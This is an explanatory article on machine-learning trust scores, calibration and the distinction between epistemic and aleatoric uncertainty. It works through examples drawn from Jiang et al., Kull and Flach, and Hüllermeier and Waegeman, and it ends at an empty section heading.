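# Trust scores and epistemic versus aleatoric uncertainty: judging when a machine-learning model's prediction can be relied on

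## What a trust score is, and two reasons a prediction can be uncertain

In machine learning, a trust score is a number that indicates how reliable a single prediction is. People compute it alongside the model's own confidence estimate because that estimate is often inaccurate. Trust scores are useful when someone has to act on an individual prediction. For example, a doctor needs to know whether a computer's diagnosis is correct for her patient, and she can't determine that from the model's average accuracy over thousands of other patients.

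*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) defines the trust score as the distance from the input to the nearest class that the model did not predict, divided by the distance from the input to the class that it did. People also use the phrase loosely for any number that rates a prediction's reliability, as the paper itself does in its introduction, so a reader who meets a "trust score" elsewhere has to check how it was calculated.

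A prediction can be unreliable because the model has learned too little, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or because the inputs do not fully determine the answer, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction matters mostly for deciding what to do next, since more training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind will not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

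### Confidence scores

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. It learns to do this from examples labeled with the correct class. Most classifiers output a number for each class along with the predicted class, and the number for the predicted class is the confidence score.

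How the number is calculated depends on the model. A neural network usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. A support vector machine draws a boundary between classes and scores an input by its distance from the boundary. A random forest averages the class probabilities of many decision trees. Jiang and colleagues list all three as standard ways to decide whether to trust a classifier, but none is guaranteed to be reliable. A softmax output of 0.83 need not mean that the model is right 83 times in 100, even though it looks like a probability. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%.

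### Calibration and ranking

There are two things to want from a confidence score, and a score can have either without the other.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it gives a probability of 80% are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces a 1920 table in which a meteorologist, Hallenbeck, sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins and recorded how often it rained in each. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) found the American agency's forecasts generally well calibrated one day ahead, but when forecasters gave an 80% chance of a flare three days ahead, one occurred only about 60% of the time.

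A score ranks predictions well if those with higher scores are more often right than those with lower scores. Someone who has time to check only a hundred predictions out of a thousand needs good ranking to find the ones most likely to be wrong, but can tolerate poor calibration. Someone who weighs the harm of a mistake against the benefit of acting needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate.

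An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of animals into several species and gets three of six predictions right, and three kinds of score are available for each prediction.

| Photograph | Prediction | Flat score | Backward score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 50% | 45% | 99% |
| B | right | 50% | 47% | 98% |
| C | right | 50% | 49% | 97% |
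| D | wrong | 50% | 51% | 96% |
| E | wrong | 50% | 53% | 95% |
| F | wrong | 50% | 55% | 94% |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated on these six predictions, since it gives each one 50% and half are right, but it is useless for choosing which photographs to check. The backward score passes a coarser calibration test that pools all six predictions, because the average score and the accuracy are both 50%. Yet it gives every wrong prediction a higher score than every right one. Hallenbeck's narrower bins would reveal this, since the three predictions with scores in the forties are all right and the three with scores in the fifties are all wrong. The inflated score ranks the predictions correctly, but it averages 96.5% even though half of them are wrong.

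A score that is calibrated at every value cannot rank backward, because predictions scored 55% are right more often in the long run than predictions scored 45%. Its only remaining weakness is that, like the flat score, it can give good and bad predictions the same value. But there are rarely enough cases at each exact value to check calibration this finely, so testers pool cases with different values and can miss a backward order within a pool. Jiang and colleagues' warning that the ranking may be unreliable even for calibrated scores therefore makes most sense if "calibrated" means calibrated as far as testers can measure.

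Fixing calibration does not fix ranking either. The usual method learns a correction from labelled cases and applies the same correction to every prediction with the same score. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, gives an example in which a reported score of 0.6 is found to really mean about 0.3. Such corrections typically use only the reported score, and Jiang and colleagues point out that they leave the order of the predictions unchanged.

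Kull and Flach (2014), in *Reliability Maps*, put a formula on what recalibration can and cannot reach. Take a problem with two classes, and let *q* be the true probability of the positive class for a given input. Collect all the inputs for which the model gives the same estimate *s*. Write μ for the average of *q* in that group and σ² for its variance. Then

average of (*s* − *q*)² = (*s* − μ)² + σ²

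The term (*s* − μ)² is the group's calibration error, and changing *s* to μ removes it. The variance σ², which Kull and Flach call grouping loss, arises because the model gives the same score to inputs whose true probabilities differ. It remains until someone trains a different model. A model that always outputs the overall frequency of the positive class has no calibration error but a large grouping loss, much like the flat score above.

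They also worked through a small synthetic case with known true probabilities. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple two-class model, to 20 points and looked at inputs to which it gave 0.5. The true probabilities there averaged 0.5675, with a variance of 0.0101. The total squared error was therefore 0.0147, of which 0.0046 was calibration error. No recalibration could remove the rest, which was more than two thirds of the total.

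### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score can be well calibrated and rank predictions well without showing why a particular prediction is doubtful. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example of this from Kull and Flach. On one day a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% and is sure of that figure. On another day she says 20%, but she has so little data that the true chance could easily be different.

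Suppose the 50% forecast is based on a thousand past days with weather like today's, of which 500 were wet. One more wet day would move the estimate to 50.05%. Suppose the 20% forecast is based on only five such days, one of them wet. One more wet day would move it to 33%, and one more dry day would move it to 17%. The 20% forecast is therefore far less settled than the 50% forecast, even though it sounds more decided.

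Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains because the chosen inputs do not determine the outcome. The uncertainty in the firm 50% forecast is almost entirely of this kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, because of its training data or its training scheme (the choice of model type, size, settings, loss function and training procedure). The 20% forecast is shaky because of epistemic uncertainty, but it carries aleatoric uncertainty too, since even a forecaster who had confirmed the figure on ten thousand days would not know whether it will rain tomorrow. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty in a prediction from all sources.

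People usually describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about its meaning.

The shorthand holds only while the inputs stay fixed, and the exact boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is disputed. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that a coin obeys classical mechanics. If we measure how someone throws it, the uncertainty becomes epistemic, because a model could learn the physics that links the throw to the landing. It can also be hard to tell from the data which kind of uncertainty is present. In his 2022 talk, Hüllermeier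 showed a sequence that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and looks random, but each number is the remainder when the previous number times 237 is divided by 971.

### The best possible classifier, and unfamiliar inputs

The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class *y* with the highest true probability *p*(*y* | *x*) given the input *x*. Its chance of error on that input is one minus that probability. When the available measurements imply a 70% chance of rain, for example, it predicts rain and is wrong 30% of the time. No classifier that uses the same inputs makes fewer errors on average, and all of its errors are aleatoric. Building one requires the true probabilities, which nobody has outside synthetic data, but it is the theoretical standard for judging real classifiers.

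Jiang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that a classifier with a high trust score on an input probably agrees there with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible. Their shared prediction can still be wrong, because where even the best classifier errs often, a classifier that agrees with it errs just as often. They state that their theorem covers unreasonable predictions and does not guarantee that the score will detect wrong ones.

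An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. A classifier built to tell cats from dogs will still label a photograph of a lorry "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence. Epistemic uncertainty should be large for such inputs.

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, tested whether estimates of the two uncertainties behave this way. They trained a neural network to estimate depth from single photographs and to output a variance for each kind of uncertainty. The average epistemic variance was 7.73 when they used a quarter of the training set, 4.38 with half of it, and 2.78 with all of it, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they gave the fully trained network indoor photographs from a different collection, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly changed.

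The results so far match what the definitions predict, but the paper's second experiment, in which a network labelled the parts of street scenes, fits them less well. On indoor scenes, the epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric estimate also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The paper nevertheless concludes that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. Although the two uncertainties are distinct by definition, an estimate of one may still include some of the other.

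### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, as TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* explains. Engineers and psychologists mostly write "aleatory" instead of "aleatoric". The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. In *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both kinds of uncertainty in Blaise Pascal's work. Pascal and Pierre de Fermat asked how players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the outcome can differ each time one plays. Shortly afterwards, Pascal treated belief in God as a wager on a fact that either is or is not true. Fox and Ulkumen also report that people tend to say "I am 90% sure" to express epistemic uncertainty and "I think there's a 90% chance" to express aleatoric uncertainty.

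Engineers adopted the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for risk analysis. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee made treating the two separately fundamental to its method. A panel of the American National Academies reviewed the work and objected, in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, that the split depends on the model. An analyst can treat earthquakes as random events across a region, or can model many individual faults about which little is known. The total uncertainty is about the same, but the epistemic share is much larger in the fault model.

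*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) draws the distinction pragmatically. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Engineers still use both categories, and still find the two kinds of uncertainty mixed together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind load on a building. The wind is aleatory, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their model of its randomness has epistemic uncertainty.

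The distinction caught on more slowly in machine learning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point to 2014 work by Senge and colleagues on medical decisions. Kendall and Gal, citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, then argued for it in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021 survey set out the concepts and the main methods.

### What the distinction is for

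The National Academies panel had a good second objection. When someone bets on a coin, the uncertainty is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic after it, while the coin is still covered. A rational person should bet the same way in both cases, which would mean that only the total uncertainty matters.

A person can often refuse to decide on the basis of an uncertain prediction, or delay the decision and try to reduce the uncertainty first. What is worth doing depends on the source of the uncertainty, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source may be irrelevant when someone is forced to decide. Henning describes a camera that inspects manufactured parts from an angle where dust and impurities look the same. More labelled pictures from that angle will not help the model, but a person can pick the part up, turn it and look again. If the training data had contained too few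 impurities, more labelled pictures might have been the easier solution. Anyone judging a single prediction therefore needs to know whether it is safe to act on and, if it isn't, what would help.

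## Tracing a model's error to its sources, and the limit each source sets

To know what would help with a doubtful prediction, we need to know where its error could have come from. *Shedding light on uncertainties in machine learning* (Del Corso, Colantonio and Caudai, 2025) traces the steps from the real relationship between causes and outcomes to the trained model. Each step can introduce a gap between prediction and reality, and most of these gaps have names.

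### From reality to the trained model

The full relationship includes every variable that affects the outcome. Modellers rarely have all of them, so the most they can learn is a simplified relationship between the inputs they choose and the outcome. The effect of the omitted variables then looks like chance. Del Corso and colleagues call the chance in the simplified relationship aleatoric inherent uncertainty, and remark that it is often just a consequence of limited knowledge.

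Their example has three variables. The first two range from 0 to 2π and the third from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the third exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a modeller records only the first two. If the third is spread evenly over its range and is independent of the other two, half of the cases at every recorded input have outcome 1, so no model can be right more than 50% of the time, however much data it learns from. If the modeller also records the third variable, a model can be right every time by checking whether that variable exceeds 0.5.

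The cap is 50% only because the third variable has no connection to the others. If the first variable tended to be high whenever the third was, a model could use it in place of the third and do better than 50%. The cap therefore depends on how much information the chosen inputs contain about the outcome, even if the decisive variable is missing.

Inherent uncertainty can also vary from input to input. In another of Del Corso and colleagues' examples, the input is a number of dice and the outcome is their total. The best guess is right one time in six for one die, but only one time in eight for three dice.

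Measurement and labelling add a second gap, called experimental uncertainty or noise, which includes sensor errors, blurred images and wrong labels. In the same example, suppose an instrument reports only whether the third variable is above 0.5, and is wrong one time in ten at random. A model can do no better than follow the instrument, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Del Corso and colleagues handle noisy inputs by redefining the relationship as one between the reading, errors included, and the outcome. An unreliable reading then has the same effect as a missing variable.

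Wrong labels, by contrast, can lower a model's measured accuracy even when its predictions are right. Suppose the model receives the exact value of the third variable, but one training label in ten is wrong at random. Nine labels in ten are still right on each side of 0.5, so with enough examples the model can learn the correct rule and make no mistakes. If the test labels have the same error rate, its measured accuracy will still be 90%, because one test label in ten is wrong.

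The next gap comes from the training scheme, which restricts the model to a set of functions called its model class. Even the best function in that class may differ from the relationship it is supposed to match. Many researchers call this difference model bias, but Del Corso and colleagues call it epistemic model uncertainty. They call the best function the "Optimal Bayesian Predictor", which is easy to confuse with the Bayes-optimal classifier, but it is only the best within the model class.

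Suppose the modeller records the third variable exactly, but uses a model that sorts it into five equal bins and learns one probability for each bin. In four of the bins, every case has the same outcome, so the model can always be right. The middle bin, from 0.4 to 0.6, contains both outcomes in equal numbers, so the best probability there is 50%. Overall accuracy is 90%, as with the faulty instrument, but now all the errors fall in the middle bin.

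Finally, training data is limited, so the trained model is only an estimate of the best model in its class. The difference between the two is epistemic approximation uncertainty. A model that can place its cut-off anywhere can represent the rule exactly, but a sample of *N* exact examples shows only that the cut-off lies between the highest value with outcome 0 and the lowest value with outcome 1. If the model uses the midpoint, its error rate averages about 1/(2(*N* + 1)), which is 4.5% with ten examples and 0.5% with a hundred.

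Del Corso and colleagues put all of this into one equation. With *R*(*x*) for the simplified relationship at input *x*, and *M*(*x*) for the trained model's prediction, it reads

*M*(*x*) ≈ *R*(*x*) + ε(inherent) + ε(noise) + ε(model) + ε(approximation)

The inherent and noise terms make up the aleatoric uncertainty, and the model and approximation terms make up the epistemic uncertainty. The equation is easiest to read as a list of reasons why a prediction and the observed outcome can differ. The inherent and noise terms belong to the outcome. For example, when a model gives heads a probability of 50%, the randomness comes from the coin toss. Del Corso and colleagues warn that the plus signs can mislead, because the size of an error may depend on the value it is added to.

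Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, add what they call procedural uncertainty to this list. Two neural networks trained on the same data can differ because they started with different random weights or saw the examples in a different order. They also count a change in the data between training and use as a separate source. Del Corso and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as a special case of approximation uncertainty, because the training data under-represent them.

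### What more data removes

For one common measure of error, the parts do add up exactly. Let *p* be the true probability that the outcome is 1 at some input, and *p̂* the model's estimate of it, which varies with the training set. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives the average squared error between estimate and outcome as

average squared error = (average of *p̂* − *p*)² + variance of *p̂* + *p*(1 − *p*)

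The three terms, bias, variance and noise, are not error rates. For example, the noise term for the faulty instrument is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but a model that follows the instrument is wrong 10% of the time.

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training set grows. In an invented example, a simple model's error includes 0.10 from noise, 0.05 from bias and 5/*N* from variance, where *N* is the number of training examples. A more flexible model has the same error from noise and only 0.01 from bias, but 20/*N* from variance.

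| Training examples | Error of simple model | Error of flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.310 |
| 375 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.155 | 0.130 |
| 5,000 | 0.151 | 0.114 |
| no limit | 0.150 | 0.110 |

Going from 100 examples to 1,000 lowers the simple model's error by 0.045. Further data can lower it by only another 0.005, because more data reduces the variance but not the noise or the bias. The flexible model can reach a lower error, but it is the worse choice until there are 375 examples. Del Corso and colleagues describe the same trade-off for neural networks. A large enough network can approximate any relationship, so its model bias can approach zero, but larger models need far more data to train.

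A learning curve shows where a model's error levels off, but not how much of the remaining error is noise and how much is bias. The simple model's curve levels off at 0.15, and the curve alone can't reveal that a third of that error is bias. The flexible model's lower floor shows that at least 0.04 of it was bias. Some of the remaining 0.11 could also be bias, since failing to find a better model doesn't prove that none exists.

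Real curves are also less tidy than this one. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cautions that the sources are not strictly separable, since changing the amount of data can make training more or less stable. More data may also reduce part of the bias. Jiménez and colleagues split bias into approximation error, which occurs because the truth lies outside the model class, and estimation bias, which comes from limited data and from regularisation (restraints during training that stop a model from fitting noise). With more data, a modeller can often relax those restraints.

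More data can even raise the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, according to a tutorial by the medical-imaging laboratory CREATIS. For instance, a handful of examples from two classes may seem cleanly separated until further examples show that the classes overlap. The early estimate was too low because it missed the overlap that was already there.

### A cap on accuracy and a limit on where to rely on a model

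Aleatoric uncertainty limits how accurate any model can be on given inputs. The limit is the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, averaged over the inputs the model will meet. If half of the inputs determine the outcome and the other half leave two outcomes equally likely, the limit is 75%. A model that reaches 75% can't get more accurate using those inputs, even though the figure looks mediocre. A reported accuracy of 95% on a large test with the same mix of inputs is most likely the result of a mistake, such as information about the answers leaking into the inputs.

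Epistemic uncertainty limits the inputs for which we can rely on the model. Approximation uncertainty can be small where training examples are plentiful and large where they are scarce. Suppose the training set contains only values of the third variable below 0.3 and above 0.7. Every cut-off between 0.3 and 0.7 fits those examples perfectly, and training might settle on 0.35. The model is then right about 0.2 and 0.8 but wrong about 0.4. If the test cases come from the same two ranges as the training cases, the model will score 100% and nobody will notice the problem.

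Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe version space learning, which would reveal it. The method assumes noise-free data and keeps every model in the class that makes no mistakes on the training set. A prediction is settled only if all the remaining models give the same outcome. Here they all predict outcome 0 for 0.2 and outcome 1 for 0.8, but their predictions for 0.4 differ.

This agreement is only as reliable as the choice of model class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of rectangles that enclose the positive examples on a plane. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all rectangles that fit the data agree on two of three new points, but if the rectangles may tilt, they agree on none. A narrower model class thus makes predictions look more certain, which is justified only if that class contains the truth. Marking out a safe region for a model in this way therefore also relies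 on the training scheme.

### Can aleatoric uncertainty be reduced?

The missing-variable example shows that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the inputs stay fixed. Repeated readings can reduce even the faulty instrument's error. If its errors are independent from one reading to the next, the majority of three readings is right 97.2% of the time.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman therefore tie both terms to a fixed setting of inputs, possible outcomes, model class and data distribution. Adding an input creates a new setting, which tends to have lower aleatoric uncertainty and higher epistemic uncertainty because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

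Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen take the more radical view that the label is ultimately the modeller's own choice, which she uses to tell other people which uncertainties she intends to reduce, according to ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review from a machine-learning conference. Their argument is about inquiries that proceed in stages. For example, an engineer may be unsure how strong the soil is under a planned building. While she can still order tests, her uncertainty is epistemic. When she stops testing and designs for whatever she might find, she treats the remaining uncertainty as aleatory. If a new test then becomes available, the same uncertainty becomes epistemic again. The label cannot describe the soil, because it changes with her plans while the soil stays the same. The review applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that can ask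 follow-up questions.

I think the argument is right about the setting but does not show that everything is a matter of choice. A modeller may decide whether to look for the third variable, but while she has only the first two, she can't get above 50% by calling her uncertainty epistemic. How often each outcome occurs among cases with the same recorded inputs doesn't depend on what anyone intends to do.

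Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think mislabeling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic can do harm, because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose a clinic uses a model on 100 similar patients, and each prediction has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the uncertainty is aleatoric and independent between patients, about ten predictions will be wrong, and hardly ever more than twenty. If the uncertainty is epistemic, the 10% might instead be the chance that the model has learned the wrong rule for all patients of this type. Then there is a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 100 errors. The expected number of errors is ten in both cases, so a clinic that looked only at each patient's 10% would miss the risk of getting every patient wrong.

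### The dispute over model bias

The model with five bins gives every case between 0.4 and 0.6 a probability of 50%, however much data it is trained on. Researchers disagree about whether to call this uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic, and the arguments on both sides appear in ICLR Blogposts.

One camp defines aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the class after infinite data. If epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that learning removes, it should all disappear as the sample grows without limit. Model bias doesn't disappear, so it has to be aleatoric. The definition is also practical, because people committed to a particular kind of model can treat its lowest achievable risk as fixed and don't have to speculate about models they will never build.

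The other camp replies that choosing a stronger model class can also reduce uncertainty. On this view, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman share, aleatoric uncertainty is only what no model could remove because the inputs lack the necessary information. Del Corso and colleagues classify model bias as epistemic, and so does *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, which calls it systematic because it persists until someone corrects the modelling assumptions. In the example, a recorded value of 0.55 fully determines the outcome, so the 50% comes from the bins.

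Now suppose the instrument, rather than the model, sorts the third variable into five bins and records only the bin. The predictions are the same as before, including the 50% in the middle, but a better model would no longer help, only a better instrument. Under the first definition, the uncertainty is aleatoric in both cases, whereas under the second it is aleatoric when the instrument does the sorting and epistemic when the model does. The second definition therefore seems preferable for deciding what to fix, because it shows whether to improve the instrument or the model.

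Much of the trouble comes from using one word for several quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) separates two quantities that people often confuse with others. The first is the entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is) that would remain in a model's prediction after infinite new data. The second is how far the entropy would fall from its present value. For a value of 0.55, the model with five bins would still have one bit of entropy after infinite data, the same as a fair coin, while the model with a free cut-off would have none. Stating which model and which quantity a figure refers to avoids the ambiguity.

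*JUCAL* (2026) argues that the definitions are consistent if the models are expressive enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman likewise think it safe to assume that flexible methods such as neural networks have almost no model uncertainty. If the model class contains the truth, its best member is the truth, so both camps agree on what is aleatoric.

That applies to the best member of the class, but training may not find it. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with synthetic data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there was almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there was much more. They trained an ensemble of neural networks, each of which estimated both the curve and the noise around it. Regularisation kept the networks from following the rapid oscillations, so they all missed the curve on the left in much the same way.

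The networks treated their own misses as noise. When a model learns a variance from the distances between its predictions and the outcomes, it ends up with roughly

learned variance ≈ true noise variance + (true average − predicted average)²

On the left, the second term made the aleatoric estimate far too large. The epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks agreed. Someone relying on these estimates would conclude that noise made the outcomes there unpredictable, when they were almost fully determined and a better-trained model could have predicted them.

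## Computing a trust score and reading it

The networks in the last example agreed because they had all missed the curve in the same way, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. A trust score avoids this problem by comparing a prediction with labelled examples instead of other models. Anyone who has the labelled examples and the prediction can compute it, without retraining the classifier or knowing how it works.

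### The two algorithms

Jiang and colleagues compute the score in two stages. The first stage runs once, before any predictions, and removes the most isolated examples of each class. The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest example, so one mislabelled example in the wrong place could otherwise make a whole class seem close.

For each example, the method finds the radius of the smallest circle centred on it that contains *k* examples of its class, counting the example itself. (With more than two features, the circle becomes a sphere.) A large radius means that the class is sparse around that example. The method then finds the smallest cut-off *R* for which at most a fraction α of the class has a radius above *R*, and removes the examples above the cut-off.

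The second stage runs for every prediction. Measure the distance from the input to the nearest remaining example of each class. Then

trust score = (distance to the nearest class the model did not predict) / (distance to the class it did predict)

A score of 1 means that the predicted class and the nearest other class are equally close to the input. A score of 2 means that the other class is twice as far away, and a score below 1 means that it is closer. The score grows without bound as the input approaches a remaining example of the predicted class.

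The trust score is related to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of its closest example. A score below 1 means a nearest-neighbour classifier using the remaining examples would have predicted a different class from the model. The score is therefore a kind of second opinion on the model's prediction, and it also measures how clear-cut that opinion is.

### A worked example

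Class A has examples at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and a stray one at (5,4). Class B has examples at (5,5), (6,5), (5,6) and (6,6). Let *k* be 2 and α be 0.2.

Because *k* counts the example itself, each radius is the distance to the nearest other example of the same class. This is 1 for A's four clustered examples and √(4² + 3²) = 5 for the stray, whose nearest neighbour in A is (1,1). With α at 0.2, the first stage can remove at most one of A's five examples, so the cut-off is 1 and it removes only the stray. All of B's radii are 1, so class B keeps all its examples.

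Suppose the classifier predicts A for an input at (4,4). The nearest B example is (5,5), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. With the stray removed, the nearest A example is (1,1), which is 4.24 away, so the trust score is 1.41/4.24 ≈ 0.33. The input is three times as far from class A as from class B, so the prediction is doubtful. If the stray were still there, the nearest A example would be 1 away and the score would be 1.41, which would seem to support the prediction.

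Here are the scores for several inputs after removing the stray, if the classifier predicts A for all of them.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 6.36 | 9.00 |
| (4, 4) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| (3, 3) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| (−5, −5) | 7.07 | 14.14 | 2.00 |
| (−100, −100) | 141.4 | 148.5 | 1.05 |

The first two scores are what one would hope for. The other three are harder to interpret, as we will see below.

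### Choosing the settings

The setting *k* determines which points count as isolated. With *k* = 2, the filter would keep two strays that lie side by side, because each has another point within a short radius. With *k* = 10, a clump of strays needs at least ten members to be kept this way. However, the filter can also remove a genuine but rare subtype, such as an unusual form of a disease with only a few recorded cases.

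Jiang and colleagues fixed *k* at 10 in all their experiments. They chose α from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on by cross-validation, testing each value on held-back parts of the training data and keeping the one that best identified wrong predictions. They report that the method's performance over many predictions was not very sensitive to either setting. A single score can still change a lot. In the worked example, the filter alone changes one prediction's score from 1.41 to 0.33. Someone deciding about one case can compute the score with and without the filter, and look at the removed examples if the two scores differ much.

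Software may also differ from the published formula. Seldon's *TrustScores* describes an implementation that measures the distance to the *k*-th nearest example of each class instead of the nearest. With *k* = 2, as in its usage example, the input (4,4) scores 0.45 instead of 0.33. It would score 0.53 even with the stray still in place, because a single stray can't be both the nearest and the second-nearest example. The software also offers a different filter, which removes the examples whose neighbours most often have a different label. By default, however, it doesn't filter at all, according to Seldon's *alibi.confidence.trustscore module*. Two people can therefore report different trust scores for the same prediction unless they also use the same settings.

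The trust score also depends on the units of the features. An input at (4,1) that the classifier labels A is 3 from class A and 4.12 from class B, so its score is 1.37. If both coordinates are in centimetres, converting the first to millimetres changes the distances to 30 and 10.8 and lowers the score to 0.36, although the case itself is unchanged. Seldon's *Trust Scores applied to Iris*, a demonstration on flower measurements, avoids this by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of units but gives every feature equal weight, including any unrelated to the class.

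Distances between raw images are often a poor guide to similarity, since shifting a picture slightly can change many pixels without changing what it shows. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow distances in any representation of the data, such as the values in one of a neural network's internal layers. They tried the network's last layer before the softmax and the layer before that, each in full and reduced to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The paper's review of related work states that later layers generally work better, but its image experiments found little difference between layers.

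Computing the trust score from an internal layer also makes it less independent of the network. If the network represents a lorry in that layer much as it represents cats, the lorry's trust score for the prediction "cat" can be high.

Most of the computing time goes to searching for neighbours. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) timed this search for a successor to the trust score that needs more neighbours per class. For 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their method took 0.77 minutes on an ordinary processor and 0.24 minutes on a graphics processor. A common image classifier took 0.79 minutes to label the same number of pictures. Memory can be a bigger problem, because the labelled examples have to remain available after training. The paper's estimate of under 300 MB for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, seems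 too low, because storing 256 numbers for each of 1.2 million images takes about 1.2 GB at the usual four bytes per number.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The input (3,3) scores 1 because it lies halfway between the two classes. The input (−100,−100) scores almost the same because it's far from both classes. We can't tell from a score near 1 which reason applies.

Very distant inputs always end up near 1. Let *d* be the distance from the input to the predicted class. Let *G* be the largest distance from any remaining example of that class to the nearest example of another class. In the worked example *G* is 7.07, the distance from (0,0) to (5,5). Going from the input to the predicted class and then on to another class can't be shorter than going straight to the other class, so the nearest other class is at most *d* + *G* away. Therefore

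trust score ≤ 1 + *G*/*d*

When *d* is 141, the score can't exceed 1.05. When *d* is 7.07, it can be as high as 2, which is the score of (−5,−5). That input's distance from class A is seven times the distance between A's clustered examples and their nearest neighbours, so nothing like it was in the training data. It scores 2 only because class B is even further away. The score is therefore most likely to mislead for inputs that lie well outside the data, but not far outside it compared with the gap between the classes.

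A simple precaution is to report *d* alongside the ratio. At (−5,−5), a score of 2 with a distance of 7.07 looks much less reassuring than a score of 2 alone. The next section covers other methods that use distance or density directly.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues support the score with Theorem 4, which assumes that each class has a region where its examples are dense. It also assumes that class *i* is more probable than class *j* at any input whose distance to class *i*'s region is less than 1 − γ times its distance to class *j*'s. The margin γ sets how much closer class *i*'s region must be.

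With a margin of 0.2 and enough data, then with high probability any prediction with a trust score below 0.8 differs from the Bayes-optimal classifier's, and any prediction with a score above 1.25 (1/0.8) matches it. The theorem doesn't cover scores in between.

The proof is short once the dense regions are known to within some error *e*. Each measured distance is off by at most *e*, so the trust score is close to the ratio of the true distances. If the score exceeds the threshold by enough to allow for this error, the true ratio exceeds it too, and the assumption implies which class is more probable. For example, if *e* is 0.1 and an input lies 2 from the predicted class's region and 4 from the nearest other region, the score must exceed 1.31 instead of 1.25. Because estimating the regions doesn't involve the classifier, the guarantee holds for all classifiers at once.

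Making *e* small can take an enormous amount of data. The paper's bound on this error includes a term proportional to *n*^(−1/(2*m*)), where *n* is the number of examples and *m* the number of features. Halving that term takes 4^*m* times as many examples, which is 16 times as many for two features but about a trillion times as many for 20. The requirement is smaller when data with many features lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, as they often do. Pictures of handwritten digits might, for example, if they differ mainly in slant, thickness and shape. The *m* in the paper's bound can then be the dimension of the surface, without any change to the algorithm.

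I think the assumption deserves more attention than the bound, because it already contains most of the conclusion. If closer classes are more probable, then comparing distances identifies the most probable class. The assumption is plausible near the training data, where we can test it with more labelled examples. At (−5,−5) there are no examples to test it with. Under the theorem, a score of 2 would still count as agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, but only if the assumption holds in that region, which nobody has checked.

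### Errors that a high score can hide

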